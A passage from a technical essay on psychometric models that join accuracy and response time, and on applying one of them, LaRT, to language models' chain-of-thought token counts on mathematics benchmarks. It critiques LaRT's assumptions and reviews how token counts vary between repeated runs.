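where X is the position of item j in person i's test, running from 0 at the first item to nearly 1 at the last. Suppose a person has τ₀ = 0 and τ₁ = 0.69 on a test of 20 items. At item 11, X is 0.5 and the person takes about 29% less time than someone who has kept to the starting speed. By item 20 the saving is 48%. The LNIRT package also has a quadratic term, with which Fox and colleagues can describe a person who works steadily at first and then hurries.

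If everyone takes the items in the same order, this model can't show whether people speed up on average. Short times near the end could mean that everyone hurried or that the last items took less work. Analysts therefore set the average change in speed to zero and estimate only how each person's change differs from that average. Giving each person the items in a random order would separate the two explanations.

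Fox and Marianti let speed change but hold ability constant, a questionable assumption if hurrying reduces accuracy. Mutak and colleagues also give ability a starting value and a rate of change, then estimate the correlation between the rates of change in speed and ability. A negative correlation means that people who sped up more than others tended to lose accuracy relative to them.

The model is hard to fit unless people differ substantially in how much they change. When Mutak and colleagues simulated data with small differences, at most 16% of the fits in any condition reached stable estimates. With larger differences, most fits succeeded, though not in every condition. A failed fit on real data may therefore mean only that people changed by similar amounts.

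In PISA data, the relation between the two changes varied across subjects and countries. Mutak and colleagues review earlier work with similarly mixed results. Domingue and colleagues examined 29 data sets and found that working faster was associated with lower accuracy on some tests but not on others. The exceptions, where faster answers were more accurate, came mainly from older participants.

Speed and accuracy can rise or fall together for several reasons. When people lose concentration, they spend time on irrelevant thoughts and make more mistakes. Practice during the test makes people faster and more accurate. Putting more effort into an item takes longer, and improves accuracy for people who are capable of solving it but may only slow down those who aren't.

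Most of these causes depend on the order of the items, which matters little for a language model that starts each item afresh. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2021) propose an extension closer to the AI case in *Variable Speed Across Dimensions of Ability in the Joint Model*. They consider it likely that people work at different speeds on items that measure different abilities, so they give each person a separate speed for each domain. They describe speed as efficiency in applying a particular skill or piece of knowledge, which resembles what τ measures when the data are token counts. An evaluator could use the same structure to give a model one pace for coding and another for mathematics, but the model would then no longer have a single overall speed.

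Becker and colleagues (2021) examined another departure, in which a person keeps one speed but that speed affects response time more on some items than on others. A version of the 2006 formula with a separate slope for each item fitted their test data better than the original. Under a common time limit, slow people are at a greater disadvantage on a test form full of items with steep slopes, because they fall further behind on those items. In the simulations, slow test takers' ability estimates differed substantially between forms with different average slopes, and the effect was largest for the most able.

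### Goldhammer's case for controlling time

The psychologist Frank Goldhammer drew a more radical conclusion in 2015. *The value of response times in item response modeling* (2015) summarises his argument that differences in how people balance speed and accuracy get mixed up with differences in ability, and that an experiment can separate the two by fixing how long everyone spends on each item. Time then no longer varies between people, so only their answers carry information about ability.

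*On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* gives the example of three people with the same trade-off curve who take a 20-item test with a time limit. One sets a suitable pace at the start and finishes. The other two work at a comfortable, slower pace and have used 90% of the time after nine items, so they must either rush the remaining eleven or leave most of them blank. The three answer sheets will differ, even though all three people would show equal ability if they worked at the same speed.

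Researchers usually measure the component skills of reading with easy items under time pressure. Goldhammer (2021) argues that ability or speed alone can be a misleading measure of efficiency in these skills, because the two depend on each other within a person.

Fixing the time has its own problems. Practice and item order can distort the comparison if the same people work under several limits, and the groups have to be comparable if different people work under each limit. Few large assessments can run such an experiment. Some psychologists also object that how people vary their pace is part of what an intelligence test should measure, and that a fixed time would remove this variation from the data.

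Goldhammer is right about comparing people at a common speed, because observational data can't show how a person would have done at a pace they never used. But the log-normal model can separate a person's pace from the demands of the items without an experiment, provided the person keeps a constant pace throughout the test.

### Evidence that accumulates to a boundary

In a diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence about an item and answers when there is enough of it. The hierarchical framework does not describe this process. Majumdar and Bhaktha's second-best model on the PISA data is a diffusion model designed to stay close to the two-parameter formula.

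The evidence Z starts at zero and changes according to

dZ = −(σ²/2) tanh((Z − μ)/2) dt + σ dW, with μ = a(θ − b)

The first term pulls Z towards μ, which depends on the gap between ability and difficulty as in the two-parameter formula. The pull is weak near μ and levels off far from it. The second term, σ dW, is random noise. The student answers correctly if Z reaches the upper boundary, +A, before the lower one, −A, and incorrectly otherwise. The response time is the time Z takes to reach a boundary, adjusted for the item's time scale and the student's speed.

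Without boundaries, the probability that Z is above zero approaches 1/(1 + exp(−μ)) as the process continues, which is the two-parameter formula. With boundaries, accuracy also depends on how much evidence the person waits for. If an item has a = 1 and a person's ability is one unit above its difficulty, lowering the boundary from A = 3.5 to A = 1.8 makes answers faster but reduces the chance of a correct answer from 82% to 70%. For a person one unit below the difficulty, the same change raises the chance from 18% to 30%, because with less evidence the chance of a correct answer is closer to 50%.

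This makes ability estimates less accurate. In Majumdar and Bhaktha's simulations, lowering A from 3.5 to 1.8 raised the typical error in these estimates from 0.375 to 0.550, while halving the number of items raised it only to 0.498. The diffusion model generated the data for these simulations, but the results support Goldhammer's concern that a test's conditions affect what we can infer from its scores.

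The model also separates two reasons why an item may take a long time. It may require more evidence, or the evidence may accumulate more slowly. About 70% of the PISA students earned full credit on each of two items, but the median time was 38 seconds on one and 153 on the other. According to the fitted model, the slower item required slightly less evidence, but the evidence accumulated about five times more slowly. Even if this explanation is wrong, the two items had similar difficulty and very different time intensity.

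Conditional independence fails in this model without any added parameter. When ability exceeds difficulty, Z is pulled towards the correct side and reaches the wrong boundary mainly through random movement early on. Later answers have had more time under the pull, so they should be more accurate. When ability is below difficulty, Z is pulled towards the wrong side, so later answers should be less accurate. An older diffusion model with a constant pull and a starting point midway between the boundaries predicts no link between time and accuracy, because its correct and incorrect answers have the same distribution of times.

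Majumdar and Bhaktha checked the prediction on hidden responses. They estimated each student's ability from the other items and split the answers to each item at its median time.

| Student's ability | Predicted for later answers | Full credit, later minus early answers |
|---|---|---|
| Above the item's difficulty | More accurate | +3.6 percentage points |
| Below the item's difficulty | Less accurate | +11.2 percentage points |

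The prediction held for students whose ability was above an item's difficulty and failed for those whose ability was below it. It still failed when the fastest 20% of responses on each item were excluded, which shrank the gap to 6.8 points, and when "early" was defined relative to each student's own predicted time. Even the success is weak support for the theory, because a simpler description fits both groups: students who took longer on an item were more often right.

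Other data sets show different patterns. Majumdar and Bhaktha cite work by Kang and colleagues in which, at shorter response times, accuracy rose with time on easy items and fell on difficult ones, as the diffusion model predicts. At longer times, both trends reversed. Among the business students in Bolsinova's data, fast answers were more accurate on easy items and slow answers were more accurate on hard ones, the opposite of the prediction. Whether accuracy rises or falls with time seems to depend on the test, so an evaluator can't assume that a pattern found in people holds for language models.

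One PISA item contributed more than any other to the failure, though without it the gap was still 3.3 points in the wrong direction. The item asked students to write their own answer about population pyramids, and 476 of the 500 students had an estimated ability below its difficulty. Excluding the fastest responses, 10% of the early answers and 35% of the later ones earned full credit, with median times of 133 and 295 seconds. Majumdar and Bhaktha suggest that the recorded time includes composing and writing the answer, and that early answers are more often incomplete, which the scoring counted as wrong. They also suspect that some students gave up quickly on items far beyond them, which a model does not allow for if it assumes that everyone keeps gathering evidence until reaching a boundary.

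## Fitting the joint model to language models' benchmark results

The hierarchical framework needs little change to fit language models. In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced response time with the number of tokens in a language model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step working it generates before its final answer. They fitted the resulting statistical model, called Latency-Response Theory (LaRT), to four mathematics benchmarks. "Latency" in LaRT refers to this token count, not to clock time.

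Xu and colleagues chose van der Linden's framework partly because it doesn't depend on any particular account of how a respondent reaches an answer. They also point out that evaluators set only an upper limit on the length of a model's working. Length is therefore part of the model's behaviour, as pace is for a person on an untimed test, and it may provide information that the answers don't.

### The equations

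For respondent i and item j, LaRT has one formula for correctness and one for the token count T:

P(correct) = Φ(a_j θ_i + b_j)

ln T_ij ~ Normal(ω_j − φ_j τ_i, λ_j)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, as in van der Linden's framework. Across respondents, ability θ and speed τ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ.

In this formula, b measures how easy the item is, because a larger b makes a correct answer more likely. The item's difficulty is −b/a. An item with a = 0.8 and b = −1.2 has a difficulty of 1.5, and a respondent of average ability answers it correctly with probability Φ(−1.2), about 0.12. If b is 0.4 instead, the difficulty is −0.5 and the probability is about 0.66.

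| LaRT | Meaning | In the notation used so far |
|---|---|---|
| a | Discrimination | a |
| b | Easiness | Difficulty is −b/a |
| ω | Average log token count | Time intensity β |
| φ | Effect of speed on the item's token count | Slope φ |
| λ | Scatter of the log counts | 1/α² |

The length formula is Klein Entink and colleagues' version, with a separate slope for each item. Xu and colleagues fix the scale through the variance of speed rather than through the slopes, so one unit of speed is one standard deviation among the respondents in the data. A respondent one unit faster than another uses half as many tokens on an item with slope φ = 0.69 and a quarter as many on an item with φ = 1.39.

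LaRT also leaves out the guessing parameter, which is reasonable for questions that ask for a number. A bigger omission is van der Linden's level-two distribution for items, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. LaRT instead estimates each item's parameters freely.

### Recovering the parameters

A model is *identifiable* when no two sets of parameter values predict exactly the same data. If two sets did, no amount of evidence could decide between them. Xu and colleagues prove that LaRT is identifiable if at least three items have a non-zero discrimination and at least three have a non-zero slope.

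Three items are enough to determine the slopes, but two are not. Log token counts on two items vary together across respondents only because both depend on speed, and their covariance is the product of the two slopes. A covariance of 0.48 could come from slopes of 0.8 and 0.6, or from 0.96 and 0.5. A third item supplies two more products. If its covariances with items 1 and 2 are 0.40 and 0.30, then φ₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64. The first slope is therefore 0.8, and the others are 0.6 and 0.5. Subtracting φ² from the total variance of an item's log counts leaves λ.

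The first slope could also be −0.8, since reversing the sign of every slope and every speed changes no prediction. Xu and colleagues rule this out by requiring the slopes to have a positive sum, and they require the same of the discriminations. A single item may still have a negative discrimination, which can help identify questions with wrong answer keys, since stronger models are marked wrong on these more often. The correlation ρ comes from how correctness on one item varies with token counts on others. The proof shows that unlimited data generated by LaRT would reveal the parameters, but it doesn't show that real models behave as LaRT assumes.

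A Gibbs sampler redraws every parameter in every cycle, which is slow with hundreds of items. Xu and colleagues instead use stochastic approximation expectation-maximisation, which draws only abilities and speeds at random:

1. A matrix decomposition of the answers and the log token counts supplies starting values.
2. Holding the item parameters and ρ at their current values, the program draws an ability and a speed for each respondent from the distribution that the answers and token counts imply.
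3. It works out how well any candidate item parameters would explain the data given those draws, and averages this function with the ones from earlier rounds. In round t the newest function has weight 1/t, so the luck of any single draw matters less and less.
4. It picks the item parameters and ρ that maximise the average, then returns to step 2 until the values settle.

The program then holds the item parameters fixed and finds the most probable ability and speed for each respondent.

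### The models and the questions

The data cover over 80 open models, which Xu and colleagues describe as having 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They range from old base models, including OpenAI's GPT-2, to models trained to reason at length, such as the small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model. Each model received every question under two prompts, and each model-prompt pair counts as one respondent. Xu and colleagues discarded the respondents that answered nothing correctly, which left 138.

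The four benchmarks contain school-level competition mathematics questions. From easiest to hardest, they are MATH500 (500 questions), AMC23 (40), and AIME24 and AIME25 (30 each).

One prompt asked for a step-by-step solution and told the model to be "clear and concise". The other did not ask for concision and included a short worked example. The software stopped each response at 10,240 tokens, which Xu and colleagues consider generous because human solutions to such problems rarely exceed 1,000. The cap left less room for reasoning models. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B averaged 8,333 tokens on AIME25, so the cap probably cut off many of its responses and may have prevented some correct answers.

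Xu and colleagues also applied a mild penalty on repeated tokens, because some models would otherwise have repeated themselves until they reached the cap. They counted the tokens in each response with the model's own tokenizer, but differences between tokenizers are small compared with the variation in response length across such a mixed set of models.

### Abler models write more

On all four benchmarks, models with higher ability had lower speed, meaning they worked longer. The estimated correlation was strongly negative on every benchmark, weakest on MATH500 and stronger as the benchmarks got harder. In simulations designed to resemble these data, Xu and colleagues set ρ to −0.8. The relationship between ability and speed is stronger and more uniform across these benchmarks than across the human tests that van der Linden reviewed.

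Xu and colleagues attribute the growth of the correlation to harder questions requiring more computation. Their own model makes this doubtful, because a question that demands more tokens from everyone has a higher ω, which doesn't affect the correlation between respondents' abilities and speeds. The mix of models is a more likely cause. An ordinary chat model can probably solve many MATH500 questions in a page of working, but few AIME questions, so high scores on AIME go almost entirely to models trained to reason at length. Weak models may strengthen the correlation further, since Xu and colleagues report that on AIME25 some models produced no valid working and gave short, wrong answers.

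A mix of two kinds of model could produce the whole correlation between ability and speed. Suppose half the respondents are chat models with an average ability of −0.9 and an average speed of +0.9, the other half are reasoning models with the signs reversed, and ability and speed are unrelated within each half. If both traits have a total variance of 1, the correlation across all respondents is −0.81. Token counts would then help an evaluator tell a reasoning model from a chat model, but not rank two reasoning models by ability. Fitting LaRT to the reasoning models alone would test this explanation.

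Xu and colleagues also suggest that LaRT offers insight into the marginal gain in ability from a larger computational budget. It can't, because ρ describes differences between respondents, not the trade-off within one respondent.

### How much length adds to the estimate of ability

LaRT's case for using token counts is that they make the estimate of ability more precise. Precision is the reciprocal of variance, and for a respondent with ability θ it is approximately

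1/(1 − ρ²) + I(θ)

I(θ) is the *test information*, the total contribution of the answers. An item with a = 0.75 that the respondent has an even chance of solving contributes about 0.36. Items that are far too easy or hard contribute almost nothing, because their outcomes are predictable.

The first term is the prior precision of ability. As in van der Linden's framework, knowing a respondent's speed τ changes the expected ability to ρτ and reduces the variance of ability from 1 to 1 − ρ². With ρ = −0.8, the variance is 0.36 and the prior precision rises from 1 to 1/0.36, or 2.78.

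The gain of 1.78 is worth about five items of the kind just described, however long the test is. It matters a good deal on a short test and hardly at all on a long one:

| Test information | Standard error, answers only | Standard error, answers and length | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.140 | 0.138 | 2% |

These figures assume that speed is known exactly. When speed is estimated from thirty items with φ = 1 and λ = 1.25, the prior precision still rises to 2.59, so the approximation is good even for a benchmark as short as AIME25. The strength of the correlation matters much more. The prior precision is 1.33 at ρ = −0.5 and 10.3 at ρ = −0.95.

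Simulations by Xu and colleagues agree with the formula. With 50 items and ρ = −0.8, LaRT estimated ability more accurately than a model of the answers alone. Its advantage shrank as the number of items rose from 20 to 200 and as ρ moved from −0.8 towards −0.2. LaRT still ranked respondents better than the answers-only model when the simulated answers followed a logistic curve and the token counts a Poisson distribution, neither of which it assumes. But those counts stayed fairly close to 800, whereas real ones often differ by a factor of ten. The simulations also still assumed that each respondent has one speed.

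The joint model gains precision by moving the ability estimate towards ρτ. Suppose ρ is −0.8 and two language models give the same pattern of answers, which alone would give an ability estimate of 0.5. One has average speed, and the other is one standard deviation slower. On a short test with a test information of 5, their estimates are 0.32 and 0.61, so the slower model gets a clearly higher estimate for the same answers. With a test information of 50, they are 0.47 and 0.52.

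For a model that fails nearly every item, I(θ) is close to zero and the token counts largely determine the ability estimate. Xu and colleagues see an advantage in items that distinguish models by response length even when nearly all answer correctly or nearly all answer incorrectly. Such items help measure speed, but they can't improve the ability estimate by more than the fixed gain in the first term.

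### The ranking swap on AIME25

Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three Alibaba models that answered AIME25 under the prompt asking for concision. Two are the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-30B. The ranks below compare only the three models.

| Model | Correct, out of 30 | Average tokens | Rank from answers only | Rank from LaRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 15 | 5,168 | 1 | 2 |
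| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 14 | 5,922 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 8,333 | 3 | 3 |

According to Xu and colleagues, Instruct ranked above Thinking because its working was longer. A rough calculation shows how strong the correlation would have to be for this to happen. Instruct used about 15% more tokens, a difference of 0.14 on the log scale. With a slope of 1 for every item, a test information of 5 and ρ = −0.8, the extra length raises the ability estimate by about 0.04. One more correct answer on an item with a = 0.75 and even odds raises it by about 0.15, so the models would not swap places. At ρ = −0.95 the increases are 0.09 and 0.08, so the extra length slightly outweighs a correct answer. AIME25 has the strongest correlation of the four benchmarks, so this is possible.

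But length can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-32B wrote far more than either of the others and stayed third. The particular items each model solved must matter too, since a correct answer on a highly discriminating item counts for more. Adding token counts to the fit also changes the estimated discriminations. The averages in the table don't show how much each of these factors contributed to the swap.

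Letting length outweigh one correct answer is statistically defensible. If two models each had a 50% chance of answering each of the 30 questions correctly, their scores would typically differ by about four through chance alone, so a lead of one is almost no evidence that a model is more able. Models with longer working were generally more able in this set, so Instruct may well do better on the next 30 questions.

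The other reading is that LaRT rewarded verbosity. Thinking solved more problems with less text, as it was prompted to do, but lost its lead. A developer could exploit this by training a model to pad its working. As long as few developers did so, ρ would stay negative and the padded model would rise in the ranking without solving any more problems.

The first reading is defensible when an evaluator wants a private prediction from a small test and the new model resembles those already in the data. The second is the more serious concern for a public ranking, because a model's score should depend on its own performance, not on that of other wordy models. If the correlation comes mostly from the contrast between reasoning and chat models, even the prediction loses its basis, since the Qwen models in this example are all strong.

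The same concern applies to Xu and colleagues' proposal that future work use LaRT to separate top models on benchmarks that have become too easy. When two models solve exactly the same items, accuracy can't rank them, but LaRT with a negative ρ will favour the one with longer answers. For example, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 earned equal scores on the Artificial Analysis index, but Fable 5.1 used nearly three times as many tokens. If their answers were otherwise equivalent, LaRT with a negative ρ carried over from small open models would rate Fable 5.1 as more able because of those extra tokens.

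### Comparisons with accuracy alone

Xu and colleagues compared LaRT in four ways with an item response model that uses only the answers. In the most demanding comparison, they used each model to predict answers it had not been fitted to. They combined AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25 into a set of 100 questions, which left 128 respondents with at least one correct answer. They estimated the item parameters from 100 of these respondents. For each of the other 28, they estimated ability from 80 questions and predicted the answers to the remaining 20, repeating this until they had predicted the answer to every question once.

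The average gap between the predicted probability and the result (1 or 0) was 0.183 for LaRT and 0.269 for the answers-only model. LaRT's gap was smaller in all five rounds, though the difference ranged from 0.013 to 0.156.

That is a large improvement, but overconfident predictions can score better on this error measure. If a model has a 70% chance of solving an item, predicting 0.7 gives an average absolute error of 0.42, while predicting 1 gives 0.30. With squared error, predicting 0.7 would score better, at 0.21 against 0.30. Some of LaRT's lead could therefore come from more extreme predictions.

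The precision formula also suggests that more accurate ability estimates are not the only cause, because with 80 questions many respondents should have enough test information for length to make little difference. The answers-only model may instead have had poor estimates of the item parameters. In another comparison, Xu and colleagues fitted both models to 100 MATH500 questions with different numbers of respondents and measured how far the estimates were from those based on all the respondents. With 50 respondents, the distance for the discriminations was 28.8 without token counts and 3.9 with them. With 75 respondents the answers-only model was slightly closer, and with 100 or more LaRT was slightly closer.

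Xu and colleagues attribute the failure at 50 to items that every respondent above some ability solves and every respondent below it fails, because the best-fitting discrimination for such an item is infinite. Token counts reduce this problem, but so would the level-two distribution for items in van der Linden's framework, which doesn't need them. Comparing the joint model with an answers-only model that has such a distribution would measure more fairly what token counts add.

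A third comparison simulated an adaptive test. Each respondent started with the same ten questions, and the program then chose whichever question had the most information at the current ability estimate. For most test lengths, LaRT's estimate was closer to its final value than the answers-only estimate was to its own. Because each model's estimates were compared only with that model's final value, this shows that LaRT settles sooner, but it would also settle sooner on a wrong value if response length were misleading.

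Xu and colleagues call the last property "validity" and measure it by consistency. They randomly divided MATH500 into five sets of 100 questions, estimated every respondent's ability from each set, and added up the variances of the 138 respondents' estimates. The total was 2.01 for LaRT, 14% lower than the 2.34 for the answers-only model. A typical respondent's estimate varied from set to set by 0.12 with LaRT and 0.13 with the answers-only model, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of 1.

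In psychometrics, *reliability* is agreement between random parts of one test, and *validity* is whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure. A model that writes at length on one random set of questions will usually do so on the other four, so scores based only on length could agree very closely across the five sets and still be poor measures of mathematical ability. To test validity, an evaluator could estimate abilities from AIME24 with and without token counts, then check which estimates better predict the number of correct answers on a different mathematics test.

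### Related models as respondents

LaRT treats the 138 respondents as independent draws from one population, but many are the same model under two prompts. Xu and colleagues list just over 80 models, so at least 55 must appear twice. Also, about a third of the listed models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family or are derivatives with "Qwen" in their names.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that querying the same model again may reduce noise but adds no independent respondent, and that related models can violate the assumption of independence. Testing a model with a second prompt adds more information than repeating the first, because the prompt can change how well the model performs, but the two results will still be close. If the two results for each model correlated at 0.9, 138 respondents in pairs would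 give about as much information about an average as 73 independent ones. The published confidence intervals for ability treat the item parameters as known, so they leave out the uncertainty that this dependence adds to those parameters.

Related respondents also weaken the prediction test. A random split will often put a model's results under one prompt among the 100 respondents used for fitting and its results under the other prompt among the 28 used for testing. Both methods benefit from this overlap, so it doesn't explain LaRT's lead, but both would probably have higher errors on a new family of models. Keeping each family on one side of the split would solve the problem.

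Later papers that cite LaRT include *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) and *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026). In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated answers under 18,000 conditions based on six language-model benchmarks and tried four common estimation methods. The methods that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings and item parameters when the set of models was small or its abilities were far from normally distributed. Xu and colleagues' algorithm was not among the four. Still, a set of 138 related models, some chat and some reasoning, is the kind of data for which Jiang and colleagues found problems, and LaRT assumes that speed, as well as ability, is normally distributed.

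### Long wrong answers and changes of pace

LaRT assumes conditional independence, so a given respondent's right and wrong answers to an item should have the same distribution of lengths. Language models can depart from this pattern. Xu and colleagues concede that some models produce long reasoning on hard items and still answer wrongly, and *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) reports that wrong answers took longer than right ones for all four models it tested.

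Although each model writes most on the problems it gets wrong, abler models can still write more than weaker ones overall, which is consistent with the negative correlation between ability and speed. But the pattern complicates the ability estimate. A long wrong answer lowers the estimate through the formula for correctness and raises it slightly through the formula for length, because LaRT can't distinguish a model that reasons thoroughly from one that is making no progress. Xu and colleagues suggest a mixture model with separate length distributions for right and wrong answers.

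None of the four comparisons tests the predicted token counts. Xu and colleagues justify the log-normal distribution by noting that chains of thought usually run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and that the log-normal approximates common count distributions when counts are large. This argument is about the shape of the distribution and leaves open whether one speed describes a model on every item.

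The fitted speeds give some reason to doubt that a single speed can describe a model on all four benchmarks. Xu and colleagues fitted each benchmark separately, so each model has four speeds, each measured relative to the other respondents on that benchmark. Qwen3-30B Instruct's speed fell sharply from the easier benchmarks to the harder ones. All models may write more on harder problems, and ω would account for that, but Instruct's token count grew faster than the typical model's. Xu and colleagues observe that some of the best models can solve simple problems with little computation. A single speed would therefore overestimate Instruct's tokens on the easy problems and underestimate them on the hard ones.

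Item slopes could account for part of this if slow models as a group lengthened their working more than fast ones. LaRT assigns the rest to λ, and with only one response per model and item, the fit can't separate that remainder from chance variation between runs.

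## Repeated runs of one model on one item: how token counts spread and what token caps hide

Repeated runs of the same model on the same item can separate the model-by-item interaction from chance variation. LaRT used only one response per model and item, so the two remained mixed together.

### Separating the interaction from noise

Let T_ijr be the token count of respondent i on item j in run r. Then

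ln T_ijr = β_j − τ_i + γ_ij + ε_ijr

The model-by-item interaction γ_ij stays the same on every run, while the noise ε_ijr varies from run to run. The interaction averages zero across items for each model and across models for each item, because τ or β absorbs any constant part. If the assumption of stable speed holds exactly, every γ is zero.

Suppose γ has a standard deviation of 0.5 and ε has one of 0.4. In a single run, we observe only their sum, which has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.16), or about 0.64. Averaging the log counts of eight runs doesn't change γ, but it reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.4/√8, or about 0.14.

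The analyst can estimate the two standard deviations from repeated runs. The spread among runs of one model on one item gives the noise variance, 0.16 here. After the analyst removes speed and time intensity, the eight-run averages have a variance of 0.27. Subtracting the noise variance of an eight-run average, 0.16/8 = 0.02, leaves 0.25 for the interaction. Correlating the residuals from one set of runs with those from another is a quicker check. The correlation would be close to zero if there were no interaction, but with these variances it would be 0.61 between two single runs and 0.86 between two averages of four runs.

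In the earlier example, model C used 64,000 tokens on an item for which the formula predicted 47,000, a gap of 0.31 on the log scale. With noise of 0.4, a gap of that size in one run is unremarkable. If the average over eight runs were still 0.31 above the prediction, the gap would be more than two standard errors from zero, so chance would be a poor explanation.

Repeated runs are a poor substitute for more items when estimating a model's overall speed. With the same standard deviations, 400 responses spread over 400 items give a standard error of 0.032 for the average log count. Eight runs on each of 50 items also give 400 responses, but the standard error rises to 0.073 because the interactions average out less over fewer items. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), which measures the cost of calls to reasoning models, likewise does not count repeated calls on a problem as additional independent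 problems.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variation in benchmark results to repeated runs, and much more to item difficulty and to interactions between systems and items. That 1% covers shifts that affect a whole pass through a benchmark. Chance variation on single items would fall into the quarter of the variance that the analysis leaves unexplained, so the noise on an item could still be considerable. The analysis also doesn't break down the variation in token counts, which could behave differently.

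### How much token counts vary between runs

Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman (2025), in *CASTILLO*, ran 13 open models ten times on each prompt from seven collections, four of which are sets of programming tasks. The average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the token counts ranged from 7% to 45%, depending on the model and the collection. If the counts are log-normal, that corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.43 on the log scale, so the 0.4 in the example is near the top of the range.

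The same data show an interaction between model and type of prompt. Most of the models wrote more on programming tasks than on general instructions such as those in the Alpaca collection, while Google's Gemma models wrote less. Each collection contributed about 1,000 to 2,000 prompts, with ten runs of each, so chance can't explain the reversal. Giving each model a single speed can't reproduce it, because the ratio of a Gemma model's output length to another model's depends on the type of prompt.

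Noise seems to be smaller on ordinary benchmark items. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, 16 times per prompt on arithmetic word problems, short programming tasks, questions about long documents, and chat. A run's token count typically differed from the median for its prompt by 11.5% (Qwen on arithmetic) to 18.2% (Llama on long documents). If token counts are log-normal, these figures correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.14 and 0.23 in log token counts.

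The noise also depends on settings such as the *system prompt*, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. Wang and colleagues compared responses to 500 programming tasks with and without a fixed system prompt. Adding it usually shortened the responses and often made their lengths less variable. The system prompt should therefore count as one of the settings that define a respondent, and an estimate of noise made under one prompt may not hold under another.

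An analyst who tests a length model against single runs will underestimate its accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a predictor on one response length per prompt. On Qwen, its average error was 81 tokens when measured against another single run and 66 when measured against the median of 16 runs. The predictor was the same in both comparisons, and the extra 15 tokens came from chance variation in the runs used to judge it.

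Those models don't produce long hidden reasoning, and there is less evidence on models that do. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) suggests that some of them vary more between runs than others. DeepSeek-R1 may solve the same problem briefly on one run and at great length on another, whereas Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 write at a stable default length. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from variation in a measure of redundancy across at most three correct responses per problem. If this is right, the 2006 model is wrong to let scatter depend only on the item, through α, and not on the respondent.

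Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, compared reasoning models' token counts with people's average response times on 160 items. Each item asked which of two hypotheses better explains the events of a very short story. Arthur first ran each model at temperature zero, a setting at which the software always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures make it pick less probable tokens more often. Arthur then ran three of the models repeatedly at higher temperatures and averaged the counts.

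For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with human times rose from 0.41 to 0.55 when the average of 25 runs replaced a single run. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.23 to 0.32. For DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 0.33 to 0.37 with ten runs, but that difference could be due to chance. Noise in single runs would weaken the correlations, and averaging reduces that noise. But the temperature changed along with the number of runs, so averaging may not explain all of the increase.

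Arthur also estimated how many runs it takes for the correlation to settle: 19 for GPT-OSS-20B, 18 for Qwen3-32B and 8 for DeepSeek-R1. These numbers are probably somewhat low. As Arthur points out, larger subsets of the runs agree more closely simply because they approach the full set, which for DeepSeek-R1 had only ten runs.

### Is the noise log-normal?

The largest test of the distribution's shape used chat prompts. In *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 prompts from real conversations, generated 100 responses to each with Llama-3-8B, and fitted several distributions to each prompt's response lengths. They wanted a better rule for choosing which request a server should handle first.

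They judged each fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. At each length, the test compares the share of observed responses up to that length with the share the fitted distribution predicts, then takes the largest gap. With 100 responses, a fit fails at the usual 5% level if that gap exceeds about 13 percentage points.

| Distribution | Prompts on which the fit passed | Fitted parameters |
|---|---|---|
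| Log-t | 93.1% | 3 |
| Log-t with ν fixed at 3.5 | 90.6% | 2 |
| Log-normal | 60.3% | 2 |
| Gamma | 32.0% | 2 |
| Weibull | 19.0% | 2 |
| Exponential | 10.7% | 1 |

A quantity has a *log-t distribution* if its logarithm follows Student's t, a bell-shaped curve with thicker tails than the normal. The parameter ν controls the thickness, and a smaller ν makes extreme responses more likely. With ν fixed, the log-t has as many free parameters as the log-normal, so extra flexibility doesn't explain its better fit. The log-normal's 40% failure rate is also hard to dismiss, because Zheng and colleagues tested each curve on the same responses they fitted it to. That makes the test lenient, so nearly every truly log-normal prompt would have passed.

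The test is a weak check on the longest responses. An error confined to the top 5% can't open a gap of more than 5 percentage points, so the failures must involve the middle of the distribution, although a few extreme runs can cause them by inflating the fitted spread. Other figures from the same data suggest that the right tail is not always heavier than log-normal. On average, the 90th percentile was 4.6 times the median and the 99th was 10.8 times. If every prompt had log-normal lengths, a ratio of 4.6 at the 90th percentile would imply about 14 or more at the 99th. A minority of prompts may draw either a short reply or a long one, which would put the 90th percentile far above the median without stretching the tail beyond it.

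Zheng and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for heavy tails. If a run has the same probability p of stopping at every token, the chance that it lasts beyond n tokens is (1 − p)^n, which falls very fast as n grows. With p = 1/1,000, about 0.7% of runs exceed 5,000 tokens and only 0.005% exceed 10,000.

The chance p of stopping at each token may also differ between runs of the same prompt, because an early choice of words can commit the model to a brief reply or a detailed one. The chance that a response runs past n tokens is then the average of (1 − p)^n over the distribution of p. At large n, almost all of this average comes from the runs with the smallest p, since the others have already stopped. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(k−1) for some positive k, the average falls in proportion to 1/n^k. With k = 2, doubling the length only divides the chance by four,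 whether the starting point is 5,000 tokens or 50,000.

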